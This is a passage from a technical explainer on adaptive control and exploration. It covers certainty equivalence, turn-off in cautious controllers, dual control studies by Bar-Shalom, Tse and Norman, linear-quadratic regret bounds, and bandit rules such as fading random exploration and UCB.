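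In one illustration, a physician knows how patients respond to the standard dose but not how the response changes with the dose. If early results lead the physician to prescribe doses close to the standard one, the physician learns almost nothing about other doses from later patients. When the model also has an unknown constant, the uninformative control is the average of all past controls. That average differs from run to run, and the simulated agents got stuck at many different values.

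### Changing worlds and shorter memories

Keskin and Zeevi tested whether a changing world would free a stuck agent. They let θ change over time while the agent kept estimating it as if it were fixed.

| How θ changes | Runs that failed to track θ |
|---|---|
| Stays at 2.5 | 20% |
| Cycles slowly between 2.5 and 4.5 | 20% |
| Follows a random walk | about 45% |
| Rises steadily, from 3.4 to 9.6 over 10,000 periods | under 4% |

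Cycling does not help because the agent sees only the product θ·x, and when x is close to 0, a change in θ has almost no effect on the response. The random walk makes this worse because θ keeps returning to values near 1, where a control near 0 is correct. An agent that tracks θ accurately therefore stops receiving information about it and may not notice when θ moves away again.

A steady drift away from 1 has the opposite effect, since the same small control produces a larger and larger response. A control of 0.1 shifts the response by 0.25 on average when θ is 2.5, and by 0.9 when θ is 9. The drift has to be fast enough for the larger response to outweigh the noise. Keskin and Zeevi prove that failure is unlikely if the distance from 1 grows like the square root of log t, where t is the number of periods, and the growth is steep enough. Part of the improvement in the table may come from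 starting further from 1 than in the fixed case.

Keskin and Zeevi's remedy is to limit the agent's memory. The agent keeps one control for a whole stretch of periods, estimates θ from that stretch alone, and then switches to the control that the new estimate recommends. Weaker controls are kept for longer. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the length of a stretch is proportional to 1/x², where x is the control, so a control of 0.1 lasts at least 100 times as long as a control of 1. By the end of any stretch the agent has enough information for a good estimate, and unlucky results from earlier stretches don't affect that estimate. Keskin and Zeevi prove that an agent using this method does not get stuck when θ is fixed. In their simulation, more than 95% of the runs ended within 5% of the true value.

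The proof is better evidence for the method than the simulation. The simulation's first stretch was 200 periods at a control of 1. That alone reduces the standard error of the estimate to 3/√200, or about 0.21, so the first estimate almost never came near the uninformative value. The agent never departs from the control it thinks best, but if its estimate did come near that value, the agent could take a long time to escape. With the simulation's settings, it would have to keep a control of 0.1 for more than 300,000 periods.

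### What feedback hides

The queue in the first section followed the rule x(next) = a·x + b·u + noise, and the agent knew a. Suppose now that it knows neither a nor b, and that it always responds to a deviation in proportion, with u = −k·x. Substituting this into the rule gives

x(next) = (a − b·k)·x + noise

The agent's data depend on a and b only through a − b·k. With k = 0.5, this value is 0.5 for a system with a = 1 and b = 1, and also for one with a = 1.5 and b = 2. Each deviation shrinks by half on average in both systems, so no amount of data will distinguish them while k stays at 0.5. If the agent changes k to 0.6, the average fraction of each deviation that remains becomes 0.4 in the first system and 0.3 in the second.

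How much this matters depends on the agent's objective. In linear-quadratic control, the system is linear and the agent is penalized for the squares of both the deviations and the adjustments. Suppose the penalty at each step is x² + u² and the noise has variance 1. The standard formulas then give these results for three systems that look identical at k = 0.5.

| True a and b | Best k | Average cost per step at best k | Average cost per step at k = 0.5 |
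|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.500 | 1.667 | 1.667 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.667 |
| 1.5 and 2 | 0.642 | 1.481 | 1.667 |

An agent that estimates a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 will choose k = 0.5. It expects each deviation to shrink by half and expects a loss of 1.667 per step. Both expectations are met even if the real system is one of the other two. In the last system, the agent's loss is about 13% higher than necessary, and the agent has no reason to suspect this. Its estimate is a decoy in the same sense as the false payoff pattern for the search tools.

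In linear-quadratic control, an agent generally can't learn the best k without also learning a and b, even though many different pairs share the same best k. Polderman's *On the Necessity of Identifying the True Parameter in Adaptive LQ Control* shows this for noise-free systems by comparing two sets of models. One set contains every model that would fit the agent's data if the agent acted on that model. The other contains every model that leads to the right control. Except in special cases, the only model in both sets is the true one.

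In practice, k changes along with the estimates, which gives the agent some of the information it needs. But these changes shrink as the estimates settle, so the agent may not get all of it. Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2018), in *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, cite earlier work showing that unmodified certainty equivalence is inefficient in these problems and does not reliably find the true coefficients.

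### Good control followed by sudden failure

Some controllers give old data less and less weight so they can follow a changing system. They can work well for a long time, fail briefly and then recover, a pattern engineers call bursting. Brian Anderson discussed it in a 2005 review of failures in adaptive control.

Suppose the true values are a = 1 and b = 2, and the agent's only goal is to cancel deviations. It has found the right response, k = 0.5, which makes a − b·k equal to 0. Its recent data show that a is half of b, but not how large either one is. As the older and more varied data lose their weight, noise can move the estimates from (1, 2) to (0.5, 1) and on to (0.01, 0.02). This does no harm at first, because each pair gives k = 0.5.

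When both estimates are close to zero, however, a tiny error has a large effect on their ratio. If the estimate of a moves from 0.01 to 0.03, k rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The real system then multiplies each deviation by 1 − 2 × 1.5 = −2. Deviations double in size and change sign at every step, so after ten steps they are about a thousand times as large.

The breakdown also provides the missing information. Data from before the breakdown show that a − 0.5b = 0, and data from during it show that a − 1.5b = −2. Together these give b = 2 and a = 1, so the agent returns to k = 0.5 and the deviations die away. The informative data then gradually lose weight, and the estimates can drift again.

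Good control makes the drift more likely because it removes the variation the agent needs for estimation. The adjustments remain an exact multiple of the deviations, and both almost vanish if there is little outside disturbance.

Forgetting was the remedy in Keskin and Zeevi's model because their method discards old data only after collecting enough for a new estimate. It causes trouble here because a controller that forgets at a fixed rate discards informative data whether or not it has anything to replace them. A language-model agent forgets in the same way if its context drops the oldest entries as new ones arrive.

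### When a wrong estimate gives the right action

The drifting estimates in the last example did no harm for a long time, and this points to a real strength of certainty equivalence. Suppose again that the agent only wants to keep deviations small and that adjustments cost nothing. With estimates â and b̂, it chooses k = â/b̂, because its model then predicts that the next deviation will be zero apart from noise:

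â − b̂·k = 0

If the estimates have settled, this prediction must agree with the data. The data depend on the true a − b·k, so that must be zero as well:

a − b·k = 0, and therefore k = a/b

The agent's estimates may be far from the truth, such as (2, 4) when the true values are (1, 2), but they still lead to the best possible control as long as they agree with the data the agent gets by acting on them.

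This helps explain the success of the self-tuning regulator, which Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark presented in a 1973 paper. The regulator refits a simple model at every step and then acts as if the model were true. *Self-Tuning Regulators* (Åström, 1975) gives an example in which the model is wrong in two ways. It assumes that b = 1, whatever the real value, and that the disturbances are independent, although a fraction c of each one carries over to the next step.

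As a result, the estimate of a is biased. But if the estimate settles at a value that keeps the system stable, successive deviations must be uncorrelated. Otherwise, the regulator could use one deviation to predict the next and would change its estimate. The only stable response that leaves the deviations uncorrelated is k = (a + c)/b, which also minimises their variance. The bias in the estimate exactly compensates for the errors in the regulator's model. In Åström's simulation, performance was very close to the best possible after 50 steps.

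The argument shows where the regulator ends up if it converges, but doesn't prove that it always does. Still, self-tuning regulators worked well in practice. By 1975 engineers had used them on a paper machine and an ore crusher, and one had steered a supertanker for more than a year. Åström notes that the simplest version needed no more than 30 lines of Fortran.

The same reasoning explains what Taylor and Anderson saw in their simulations. Sternby (1978), in *Certainty Equivalence and An Identification Problem from Econometry*, analysed their model, in which the agent chooses u₁, u₂ stays constant, and the output is b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ plus noise. Suppose that u₂ = 1, the target is 5, and the true coefficients are 2 and 1, so the right choice is u₁ = 2. An agent that estimates the coefficients as 1 and 3 also chooses u₁ = 2, and it gets the output it expects. A line of wrong estimates has this property,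 so the agent can reach the right control without learning the coefficients.

Lai and Robbins gave a counterexample to Sternby's conclusion that the control always converges to its desired value. When the control has limits, it may not converge, because an agent at its limit can keep missing the target without being able to act on its estimate.

van Schuppen (1994), in *Tuning of Gaussian Stochastic Control Systems*, asked which aims make wrong estimates harmless in this way. Minimising the variance of the output is one. Another is pole placement, in which the engineer specifies how quickly deviations should die away. Linear-quadratic control is not among them. van Schuppen conjectured that wrong estimates are harmless exactly when the output alone is enough to determine how well the controller is meeting its aim.

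The three systems in the earlier table suggest why the penalty on adjustments matters so much. An agent that only cancels deviations can tell when it has succeeded, because the remaining deviations are then uncorrelated. A linear-quadratic agent can measure its average cost but can't tell from it whether a better response exists, because a cost of 1.667 is the lowest possible in one of those systems and 13% above the minimum in another.

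### A little noise in linear-quadratic control

Wrong estimates can do lasting harm in linear-quadratic control, but adding a small random amount to each adjustment is a crude remedy that works surprisingly well. The adjustments are then no longer an exact multiple of the deviations, so the agent can use its data to tell a and b apart.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, found that the extra cost of acting on an estimate grows with the square of the estimation error. Halving the error therefore cuts the extra cost to a quarter. This makes it possible to work out how much noise to add. If the agent adds noise of variance s² for T steps, then, leaving out constants,

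- the noise itself costs about T·s² in total;
- the estimation error falls to about 1/(s√T), so acting on the estimate costs about 1/(s²T) per step, or 1/s² over T steps.

The sum T·s² + 1/s² is smallest when s² = 1/√T, where both terms equal √T. An agent that does not know T in advance can shrink the variance over time as 1/√t. Its total regret grows roughly as √T, so its average regret per step falls towards zero.

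An earlier method by Dean and colleagues used a controller designed to tolerate model errors. The upper bound on its performance loss was proportional to the error rather than its square, and the same kind of calculation gives a regret of about T^(2/3). Over a million steps, that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for a regret of T^(1/2), again leaving out constants.

However, the agent has to start from a fairly good estimate. Mania and colleagues point out that guaranteeing stability requires a much smaller error with certainty equivalence than with the error-tolerant controller. They conclude that allowing for errors in the model is important when uncertainty is moderate.

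Simchowitz and Foster (2020) proved in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that no algorithm can in general bring the regret down to logarithmic growth, as many researchers had hoped a more sophisticated method would. (LQR stands for linear-quadratic regulator.) Starting from a system with coefficients a and b and best response k, their proof considers neighbours with coefficients a + δ·k and b + δ. In the table, the system (0.8, 0.6) has a best response of k = 0.5, and the other two systems are its neighbours, with δ = 0.4 giving (1, 1) and δ = 1.4 giving (1.5, 2). An agent that uses k can't tell the neighbours apart, but their best responses differ. To keep its regret low in all of them, the agent must find out δ, and it can do so only by departing from k, which adds regret if k was right. The best trade-off between learning δ and staying close to k gives a regret of order √T.

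Certainty equivalence with added noise achieves this rate, and Simchowitz and Foster show that its regret also has the best possible dependence on the number of state variables and controls. An agent with extra knowledge can do better. If it already knows b, for instance, it can work out a from its measurement of a − b·k without experimenting. Faradonbeh and colleagues prove that regret can grow logarithmically when the agent has side information of this kind, such as which coefficients are zero.

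These results describe how regret grows over long periods, so they don't rule out a benefit from carefully planned probes when only a few decisions remain, as in Bar-Shalom and Tse's two-step problem.

### Which problems allow an agent to trust its best guess?

Certainty equivalence is safe in the long run if every estimate that agrees with the data gathered by acting on it also leads to the right action. Slivkins and colleagues say there is no decoy when this condition holds, and van Schuppen calls a controller that meets it "tuning". The agent's estimates must also converge, and the agent must be free to take the actions they call for.

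If the condition fails, the next thing to look at is the cost of exposing a wrong estimate.

| Problem | Can a wrong estimate fit the data and give a wrong action? | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Two tools whose success rates have a known sum | No | Ordinary use |
| Cancelling deviations at no charge | No | Not needed for good control |
| Keskin and Zeevi's model | Yes | Small variations in the control, or adaptive memory |
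| Linear-quadratic control | Yes | Small added noise |
| Two unrelated tools | Yes | Using the other tool |

Small variations are enough in linear-quadratic control because the same few coefficients determine the effect of every adjustment, so a slightly different adjustment gives information about much larger ones. Small variations also sacrifice little performance, since the loss grows with the square of their size. An agent choosing between unrelated tools learns about the better tool only by using it, and loses the full difference in performance whenever it tests a worse one. It therefore needs a rule for deciding when another try is worthwhile.

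Sometimes changing circumstances make an agent vary its actions even though it hasn't decided to experiment. Sternby found that frequent changes to the target would allow the estimates to converge. Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy agents can succeed when they face sufficiently diverse situations and the payoffs depend linearly on those situations. The variation has to be in the agent's action or the situation in which it acts. In Keskin and Zeevi's model, the unknown θ could keep varying forever without helping an agent whose control had settled near 0.

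The coding agent can meet the same problem if it guesses that a project stores times in UTC when the project actually stores London time. London time and UTC are the same in winter, so if all the test data come from January, every edit based on the wrong guess passes every test. More tests on January data would not reveal the mistake, but one July record with a known UTC time would.

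## What goes wrong when an agent is careful but never experiments?

A cautious agent avoids some of the mistakes of certainty equivalence by doing less the more uncertain it is. But it still ignores what its actions will teach it, and because it does less, it also learns less.

### How uncertainty shrinks an action

The queue follows the rule x(next) = a·x + b·u + noise, and the agent's belief about the gain b has mean μ and variance σ². Leaving out the noise, the expected squared deviation at the next step is

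(a·x + μ·u)² + σ²·u²

When the objective does not penalise adjustments, a certainty-equivalent agent makes the first term zero by choosing u = −a·x/μ. A cautious agent minimises the sum by choosing u = −aμx / (μ² + σ²), the certainty-equivalent adjustment multiplied by μ²/(μ² + σ²). This multiplier is close to 1 when the estimate is precise, 1/2 when the estimate is as large as its standard deviation, and close to 0 when the estimate is very uncertain.

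Suppose that x = 1, a = 1, μ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, that adjustments carry no penalty, and that the noise has variance 1. The expected squared deviations below exclude the noise, which would add 1 to each.

| Choice | Adjustment u | Expected squared deviation | Variance of b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the setting alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Certainty-equivalent | −2 | 4 | 0.2 |

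The certainty-equivalent agent expects to remove the deviation completely. But its belief gives a 31% chance that the gain is negative, in which case an adjustment of −2 pushes the queue further from its target. On average, the agent would do better to leave the setting alone. This is true whenever the standard deviation of the gain is larger than the estimate. The cautious agent expects to do better than leaving the setting alone unless its estimate is exactly zero.

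The last column shows the price of this safety. One bold adjustment removes 80% of the variance, and one careful adjustment removes 14%.

### Turn-off

Now let the variance be 25 instead of 1, with everything else the same. The cautious adjustment is −0.5/25.25, or about −0.02, and the agent expects it to reduce the squared deviation only from 1 to 0.99. The variance of the gain falls from 25 to 24.76, so at the next step the agent has nearly the same belief and again does almost nothing. This is called turn-off: uncertainty makes the agent's actions so small that it learns nothing more. Control engineers have known of it since at least 1971, when Wittenmark devoted a report to it, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*.

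The information in a reading grows with the square of the adjustment, so the agent needs 10,000 readings at an adjustment of 0.02 to learn as much as it would from one at 2. A different estimate of the gain would not help much, because for a given standard deviation σ, the cautious adjustment is at most a·x/(2σ), which it reaches when μ = σ. With a standard deviation of 5, the agent never adjusts the setting by more than a tenth of the deviation, whatever its estimate.

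Klenske and Hennig's claim that a turned-off system "will never learn or act" is true only in the limit of unlimited uncertainty. With a variance of 25, the agent learns at a rate that depends on what happens to the deviations it leaves uncorrected. If a deviation of 1 returns every round, as the vibration of a machine might, the variance takes about 50 rounds to halve. In the queue with a = 1, uncorrected deviations add up. If the squared deviation grows by 1 each round, the variance halves in 11 rounds, but only because the queue has drifted far from its target and larger deviations call for larger adjustments.

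Doing almost nothing is the right choice for an agent with one round left, but it becomes a mistake when there are more rounds. Suppose a deviation of 1 returns every round and the agent tries an adjustment of −0.2. The expected squared deviation in that round is 1.81, which is 0.82 more than with the cautious adjustment. But this one reading halves the variance of the agent's estimate, so its expected squared deviation in the next round, averaged over all possible readings, is 0.65 instead of 0.98. Within three further rounds, these reductions make up for the extra 0.82. The cautious agent never tries the experiment, even with a thousand rounds left, because it chooses each adjustment as if the current round were the last.

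The optimal controller instead becomes active when the gain is very uncertain. Rantzer's *Dual Control* describes this behavior in two numerical solutions for an integrator, one by Åström and Helmersson and another in which the unknown gain has only two possible values. Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, adds that the optimal controller stays close to the cautious one when the deviation is large, but makes larger adjustments than the cautious and certainty-equivalent controllers when the estimate is poor and the deviation is moderate. A large deviation already leads the cautious controller to make an informative adjustment, so deliberate probing adds less.

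### Why changing systems suffer most

If the gain is constant, a turned-off agent learns slowly, but its uncertainty never increases. If the gain drifts, old readings become less relevant, and the variance of the agent's estimate rises between readings. The agent then has to learn at least as fast as the gain changes, but caution limits how fast it can learn.

The limit follows from the cautious formula and the first section's formula for the variance left after a reading. However uncertain the cautious agent is, one reading reduces its variance by at most a²μ²x²/Q, where Q is the noise variance. With a deviation of 1, an estimate of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, this limit is 0.25. If the drift adds 0.5 to the variance every round, the variance rises by at least 0.25 a round as long as the deviation and the estimate stay near these values. An agent that starts with a variance of 1 then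 has a variance above 25 after 100 rounds, and its adjustment has shrunk from 0.4 to less than 0.02.

By then the agent would benefit from learning more about the gain. It assigns an 84% chance to the gain now being at least twice as strong as its estimate, in one direction or the other, so it could remove the deviation with a small adjustment if it knew which direction to choose. A certainty-equivalent agent with the same estimate keeps making adjustments of −2. After each reading, the variance of its belief about the gain is below Q/u² = 0.25, so the variance never exceeds 0.75 when the agent next acts. Some of its adjustments are badly wrong, but it doesn't lose track of the gain.

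The limit on learning contains the squares of both the estimate and the deviation. This agrees with Ritschel's observation in lecture notes that turn-off usually occurs when the gain or the control signal is small. Ritschel concludes that cautious control is useful when the coefficients are constant or nearly constant, but generally unsuitable for systems that change. Turn-off can also follow a period of success, because an agent that has had only small deviations to correct may know almost nothing about a drifting gain when the next large disturbance arrives.

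Simulations of drifting systems support this reasoning. *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Cervin, 1998) computed an approximate dual controller for an integrator with a changing gain, and it performed much better than both the certainty-equivalent and the cautious controllers. Åström simulated a dual controller on an integrator whose gain varied tenfold in size and changed sign, which caused the controller little difficulty. It was already probing well before the sign changed, and it switched between caution and probing while the gain passed through zero.

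### Tests on helicopter vibration

Much of the evidence about turn-off comes from attempts to reduce vibration in helicopters. A controller can make small, rapid changes to the pitch of the rotor blades, and the resulting forces cancel some of the vibration. The exact effect of each pitch change on the vibration at each point of the aircraft is unknown, so the controller has to estimate a table of gains while it works.

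*Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon* (Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis, 1985) reports simulations of a simplified linear model of this problem. The cautious controller turned off in many runs. A dual controller avoided turn-off and did significantly better than both the cautious and the certainty-equivalent controllers. The model's gains were constant, so the study shows that turn-off can happen without a changing system, but not whether change makes it worse. *Dual adaptive control* (Mookerjee, 1988), a later report on the same kind of model, describes slow convergence of the estimates as characteristic of the cautious controller. *An adaptive dual controller for a MIMO-ARMA system* (Mookerjee and Bar-Shalom, 1989) again reports turn-off and very slow convergence, in a system whose output also depends on its past.

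*Turn-off Reduction for the Cautious Regulator* (Sternby, 1978) describes the cautious controller as easy to derive and apparently good in many cases, but with turn-off as its serious drawback. *An investigation of adaptive controllers for helicopter vibration* compared controllers on three kinds of model, including one with slowly changing gains, and found that the cautious controller sometimes gave unacceptable vibration.

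One helicopter study reached a different conclusion. In *Comparison of Three Controllers Applied to Helicopter Vibration*, Leyland (1992) tested certainty-equivalent, cautious and dual controllers on a randomly generated model whose gains changed with every turn of the rotor. With few exceptions, the certainty-equivalent controller reduced vibration the most. Leyland varied, over several orders of magnitude, the weight that the other two controllers gave to uncertainty. They generally matched the certainty-equivalent controller's performance only when this weight was so small that they behaved the same way.

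Several features of the test favoured certainty equivalence. Each gain rose by a random amount between 0 and 0.001 per turn, or about 0.05 over 100 turns. Most gains started between −0.03 and 0.03, so by the end the controls had a stronger effect and their readings carried more information. A steady drift like this also rescued most certainty-equivalent agents in Keskin and Zeevi's simulations. Leyland also chose the model's random sequence by how well the certainty-equivalent controller did on it. The controller's first-step improvement was only 19.4% on the original sequence, so Leyland tried others and settled on one that gave 67.0%.

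Leyland's explanation is that the cautious and dual controllers kept too simple a record of their uncertainty. They used one set of variances and covariances for all the rows of a table, even though the rows varied independently. If this is right, an agent that misjudges how much it knows can do worse by allowing for its uncertainty than by ignoring it.

### Splitting the expected cost into three parts

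Bar-Shalom and Tse worked out how to compare the benefit of an experiment with its cost. For each possible first action, their method predicts the state that the action leads to and the certainty-equivalent actions that would follow it. It then approximates the effect of departures from this predicted path. The expected cost of the first action becomes the sum of three terms:

- The deterministic term is the cost if everything goes as the best estimates predict.
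- The caution term is the extra cost of present uncertainty and of noise still to come. The first action cannot reduce these uncertainties, but it affects how much harm they do. A large adjustment through a poorly known gain, for instance, makes the next deviation very uncertain.
- The probing term is the extra cost of the uncertainty that will remain when the agent makes its later decisions. An informative first action reduces it.

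A certainty-equivalent agent minimises only the deterministic term, while a dual agent minimises the sum of all three.

To calculate the probing term, the agent has to know how much it will learn from a reading before it takes the reading. This is possible in the queue because the variance after an adjustment depends on the size of the adjustment, not on the result. Statisticians call this preposterior analysis. The method weights the remaining uncertainty by how much that uncertainty will matter to later decisions, so learning about a coefficient that affects no later decision has no value.

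### Seven problems with two decisions

Bar-Shalom and Tse tested their method on seven versions of a small problem. The system is the familiar one with a constant push added at every step, and it starts on target. The agent knows everything except the gain and makes two adjustments. It tries to minimize half the sum of the squared deviations and a penalty on the squared adjustments. Case VII leaves out the first deviation.

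They simulated 10,000 runs for each first adjustment and searched for the one with the lowest average loss. In each run, they drew a true gain from the agent's prior, generated the first reading, updated the estimate and applied the best possible second adjustment. They used the same random numbers for every method to make small differences in loss easier to detect.

They compared five approximate methods with this optimum. The cautious planner in the table chooses its adjustments as if it will learn nothing more, then replans after each reading. The table leaves out two other methods, by Elizabeth MacRae and Gregory Chow, that make some allowance for learning. Each entry gives the average cost, with the first adjustment in brackets.

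| Case | Certainty-equivalent | Cautious planner | Bar-Shalom and Tse's dual method | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 18.16 (2.53) | 17.24 (1.71) | 17.35 (1.33) | 17.23 (1.63) |
| II | 17.18 (5.30) | 12.53 (2.69) | 12.65 (2.00) | 12.50 (2.46) |
| III | 18.47 (5.30) | 14.55 (2.69) | 15.07 (2.04) | 14.54 (2.85) |
| IV | 24.10 (0) | 24.10 (0) | 18.70 (2.40) | 17.60 (1.67) |
| V | 2.114 (1.51) | 1.889 (0.77) | 1.933 (0.58) | 1.881 (0.89) |
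| VI | 1.563 (1.25) | 1.414 (0.62) | 1.422 (0.55) | 1.411 (0.70) |
| VII | 0.656 (0.34) | 0.633 (0.49) | 0.681 (0.08) | 0.605 (0.85) |

In case I, the estimated gain is −0.5, with a variance of 0.5, and the push is 3.5. The deterministic term is smallest at an adjustment of 2.53. As the adjustment grows, the caution term rises faster than the probing term falls, so the best first adjustment is 1.63, well below the certainty-equivalent choice.

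The cautious planner does almost as well as the optimum here because the push forces it to act, and it learns about the gain as a side effect ("accidental" learning, in Tse's sense). Its adjustment of 1.71 reduces the variance of the gain from 0.5 to 0.06, so a deliberate probe could add little.

Case IV is the example from the first section, in which the best estimate of the gain is zero. Four of the five approximate methods, including MacRae's and Chow's, leave the setting alone at both decisions. Without control, the push takes the average deviation to 3.5 and then 5.95, and the average cost is 24.10.

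The optimal first adjustment of 1.67 adds about 1 to the cost of the first step. An adjustment of −1.67 would be just as good, since the gain is as likely to be negative as positive. Either one reduces the variance from 0.5 to 0.06, so the agent can adjust in the right direction at the second step, and the total cost falls to 17.60. The dual method makes a larger first adjustment than necessary, 2.40, but still achieves 83% of the possible reduction in total cost.

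Yet the dual method did worse than the cautious planner in the other six cases, and its first adjustment was too small every time. Norman (1976), in *First Order Dual Control*, traces part of the difference to how the dual method handles the covariances between the state and the unknown gain. Without the covariance term, its first adjustment in case I would be 1.75, which is closer to the optimum than 1.33. An agent designed to look ahead can still choose badly because it approximates the future poorly.

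Cases II and III differ only in the noise variance, which rises from 0.2 to 1. The certainty-equivalent agent and the cautious planner each make the same first adjustment in both cases, because this noise adds a fixed amount to the loss whatever they do. The optimal adjustment rises from 2.46 to 2.85, because the agent learns less from ordinary control when readings are noisier, which makes a larger adjustment worthwhile. The dual method's adjustment rises only from 2.00 to 2.04.

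Bar-Shalom and Tse conclude that caution outweighs probing in every case except IV. Case VII fits this less well, because the optimal first adjustment (0.85) is larger than the certainty-equivalent one (0.34). The first deviation isn't penalized in Case VII, so the agent can experiment then with little penalty.

They attribute the cautious planner's good results to accidental learning and the short horizon. The agent makes only two decisions, so it can use what it learns only once. The test also gave every method the best possible second adjustment, so it measured only the harm done by a poor first one. The test is therefore weak evidence about agents that act many times.

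### When the horizon is longer

Norman compared similar methods over ten decisions, in a system with three unknown coefficients. Each run began with five earlier observations, so the initial estimates were poor. The target stayed at 0 for nine periods and then, in most cases, jumped to a new value in the tenth. Adjustments added very little to the cost, so the main difficulty was estimating the gain accurately before the jump. The table gives average costs over 100 runs. The first four rows use a gain of 0.1 and almost no carry-over, and the last uses a gain of 1 and full carry-over.

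| Carry-over and final target | Certainty-equivalent | Cautious | Dual method | Coefficients known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none, 0 | 17.4 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| Almost none, 10 | 32.0 | 46.5 | 18.7 | 5.7 |
| Almost none, 100 | 1,726 | 3,512 | 163 | 54 |
| Almost none, 1,000 | 161,511 | 83,697 | 5,963 | 4,947 |
| Full, 10 | 72.1 | 15.1 | 19.0 | 5.2 |

When the target never moves, the cautious controller does slightly better than the dual controller. Knowing the gain becomes more valuable as the target's jump grows, and with a target of 100 the cautious controller's loss is more than 20 times the dual controller's. Probing does little harm in these cases because a bad adjustment spoils only one period.

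The certainty-equivalent controller also beats the cautious one when the target is 10 or 100. With a target of 100, it had both stronger evidence about the system before the last decision and a lower final loss in 70 of the 100 runs. Its larger actions produced more information, although it didn't choose them for that purpose. But caution doesn't always mean smaller actions. When several coefficients are unknown, the cautious formula includes their covariances, which can make an adjustment larger or smaller. Norman found that the cautious controller came to take larger actions than the certainty-equivalent one as the final target grew.

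With full carry-over, the cautious controller instead beats the dual method. Norman repeated this case twice more, and the pooled averages were 15.9 and 20.5. Carry-over makes the system vary more on its own, so the agent learns more without experimenting. It also increases the loss from experimenting, because the effects last into later periods.

In one of these runs the true gain was 1, but the first estimate was 0.157. The dual method chose an adjustment of −8.1, which it expected to move the system by about 1.3. The system moved by about 8, and the method had to correct this in the next period. Its total cost was 47.7, compared with 12.4 for the cautious controller. An approximate dual agent uses its uncertain estimate to predict how much an experiment will add to the total cost, so it can underestimate this when it has the most to learn.

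Even in this system, probing was worthwhile once enough depended on the last decision. Norman raised the final target from 10 to 1,000 and ran the comparison 20 more times. The cautious controller's average cost was 10,225, compared with 2,737 for the dual method, whose better final decision more than made up for mistakes in its early experiments.

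## Which simple rules come close to the ideal?

The cautious controller needs only one formula, and its main fault is turn-off. Many engineers have kept the formula and tried to fix the fault. Bandit researchers began with other simple rules, such as trying options at random or favouring those that might turn out best. All these rules make an agent experiment without planning its whole future, but some lead to much better experiments than others.

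### Repairs to the cautious controller

Ritschel lists four repairs. The simplest is a minimum action size. If the cautious adjustment is smaller than a chosen minimum, the agent increases it to that size in the same direction. In the queue example with a gain variance of 25, the cautious adjustment was −0.02. A minimum of 0.2 turns it into −0.2, the experiment that made up for its losses within a few rounds. But the minimum still applies after the agent has learned the gain. If the gain is 5 and the queue is 0.1 above its target, the right adjustment is −0.02, and the forced adjustment of −0.2 leaves the queue 0.9 below. Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020), in *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control*, similarly object that a method that forces the controller to keep disturbing the system can probe too much once little uncertainty remains.

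A cap on uncertainty avoids this problem by requiring an adjustment large enough to bring the variance of the gain below a limit after the next reading. While the variance is larger than the squared estimate, the limit is a fixed fraction of the current variance. After that, it is a fixed fraction of the squared estimate, so an agent that already knows a constant gain well does not need to probe further. Requiring the variance to halve again gives an adjustment of 0.2 in the queue example. However, the agent must meet the cap no matter how much loss the experiment causes.

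The third repair adds a reward for information to the objective. In one version for the queue, the agent minimises

(a·x + μ·u)² − ρ·σ²·u²

where ρ is a weight that the designer chooses. Setting ρ to −1 gives the cautious controller, 0 gives certainty equivalence, and a positive value gives larger adjustments than either. But the expression has a minimum only if ρσ² is less than μ². With an estimate of 0.5 and a variance of 25, any weight above 0.01 makes ever larger adjustments look better. The designer can instead penalise the variance that will remain after the next reading, which removes this problem but can create several local minima, so the agent has to search for the best adjustment numerically.

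Parsi and colleagues point out that such a term needs tuning, and that a smaller variance does not always improve control. Their own controller predicts how the next reading would narrow the set of possible models, then calculates the worst-case cost over the narrower set, so information counts only if it reduces that cost. The controller must still respect its safety limits under every model in the original set, so it can't run a dangerous experiment on the assumption that the result will be favourable. The drawback is a harder optimisation problem at every step.

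Finally, the agent can add a test signal to its adjustments, all the time or at chosen moments. The random noise that works well in linear-quadratic control is one such signal. Campi and Kumar (1998) note in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* that the signal must be small or rare enough not to raise the long-run cost.

None of Ritschel's four repairs accounts for anything beyond the next reading. In *Analysis of Approximations to Dual Control*, Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark (1999) compared several approximate dual controllers and concluded that success depends on considering how the unknown coefficients will change.

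### Random exploration that fades

An agent choosing among separate options can use the option that looks best most of the time and pick one at random otherwise. With a fixed share of random choices, it goes on wasting rounds long after it has found the best option. A common remedy is to make the probability of a random choice in round t equal to

k / (k + t)

With k = 10, the chance of a random choice is 50% in round 10 and 1% in round 990, and the agent makes about 46 random choices in its first 1,000 rounds. This total keeps growing, but more and more slowly, so the agent never permanently abandons an option, whereas the greedy agent can.

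The drawback is that the agent chooses its experiments blindly, so it is as likely to test an option that has failed 50 times as one it has never tried. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) compares this rule with an approximate form of Thompson sampling, a better-directed rule described below, in a simulated problem with 100 actions whose payoffs came from a small neural network. Reducing exploration over time worked better than keeping it at a fixed rate, but even the best-tuned schedule did worse than approximate Thompson sampling.

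### Optimism

An optimistic agent asks how good each option could plausibly be and chooses the one with the highest answer. If the option is as good as hoped, the agent gains. If it isn't, the results lower the agent's estimate, and it moves on. The best-known version, UCB1 (UCB stands for upper confidence bound), gives each option the score

average reward + √(2 log t / N)

where N is the number of times the agent has used the option in t rounds.

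Suppose that after 100 rounds, one search tool has succeeded in 57 of 95 tries and another has failed in all five. Their scores are 0.91 and 1.36, so the agent tries the second tool again. No success rate can be 1.36, which shows how loose the bound is. Bayes UCB instead scores each option at the success rate that, under the agent's belief, the true rate has only a 1/t probability of exceeding. With uniform priors, the scores are 0.71 and 0.54, so the agent stays with the first tool.

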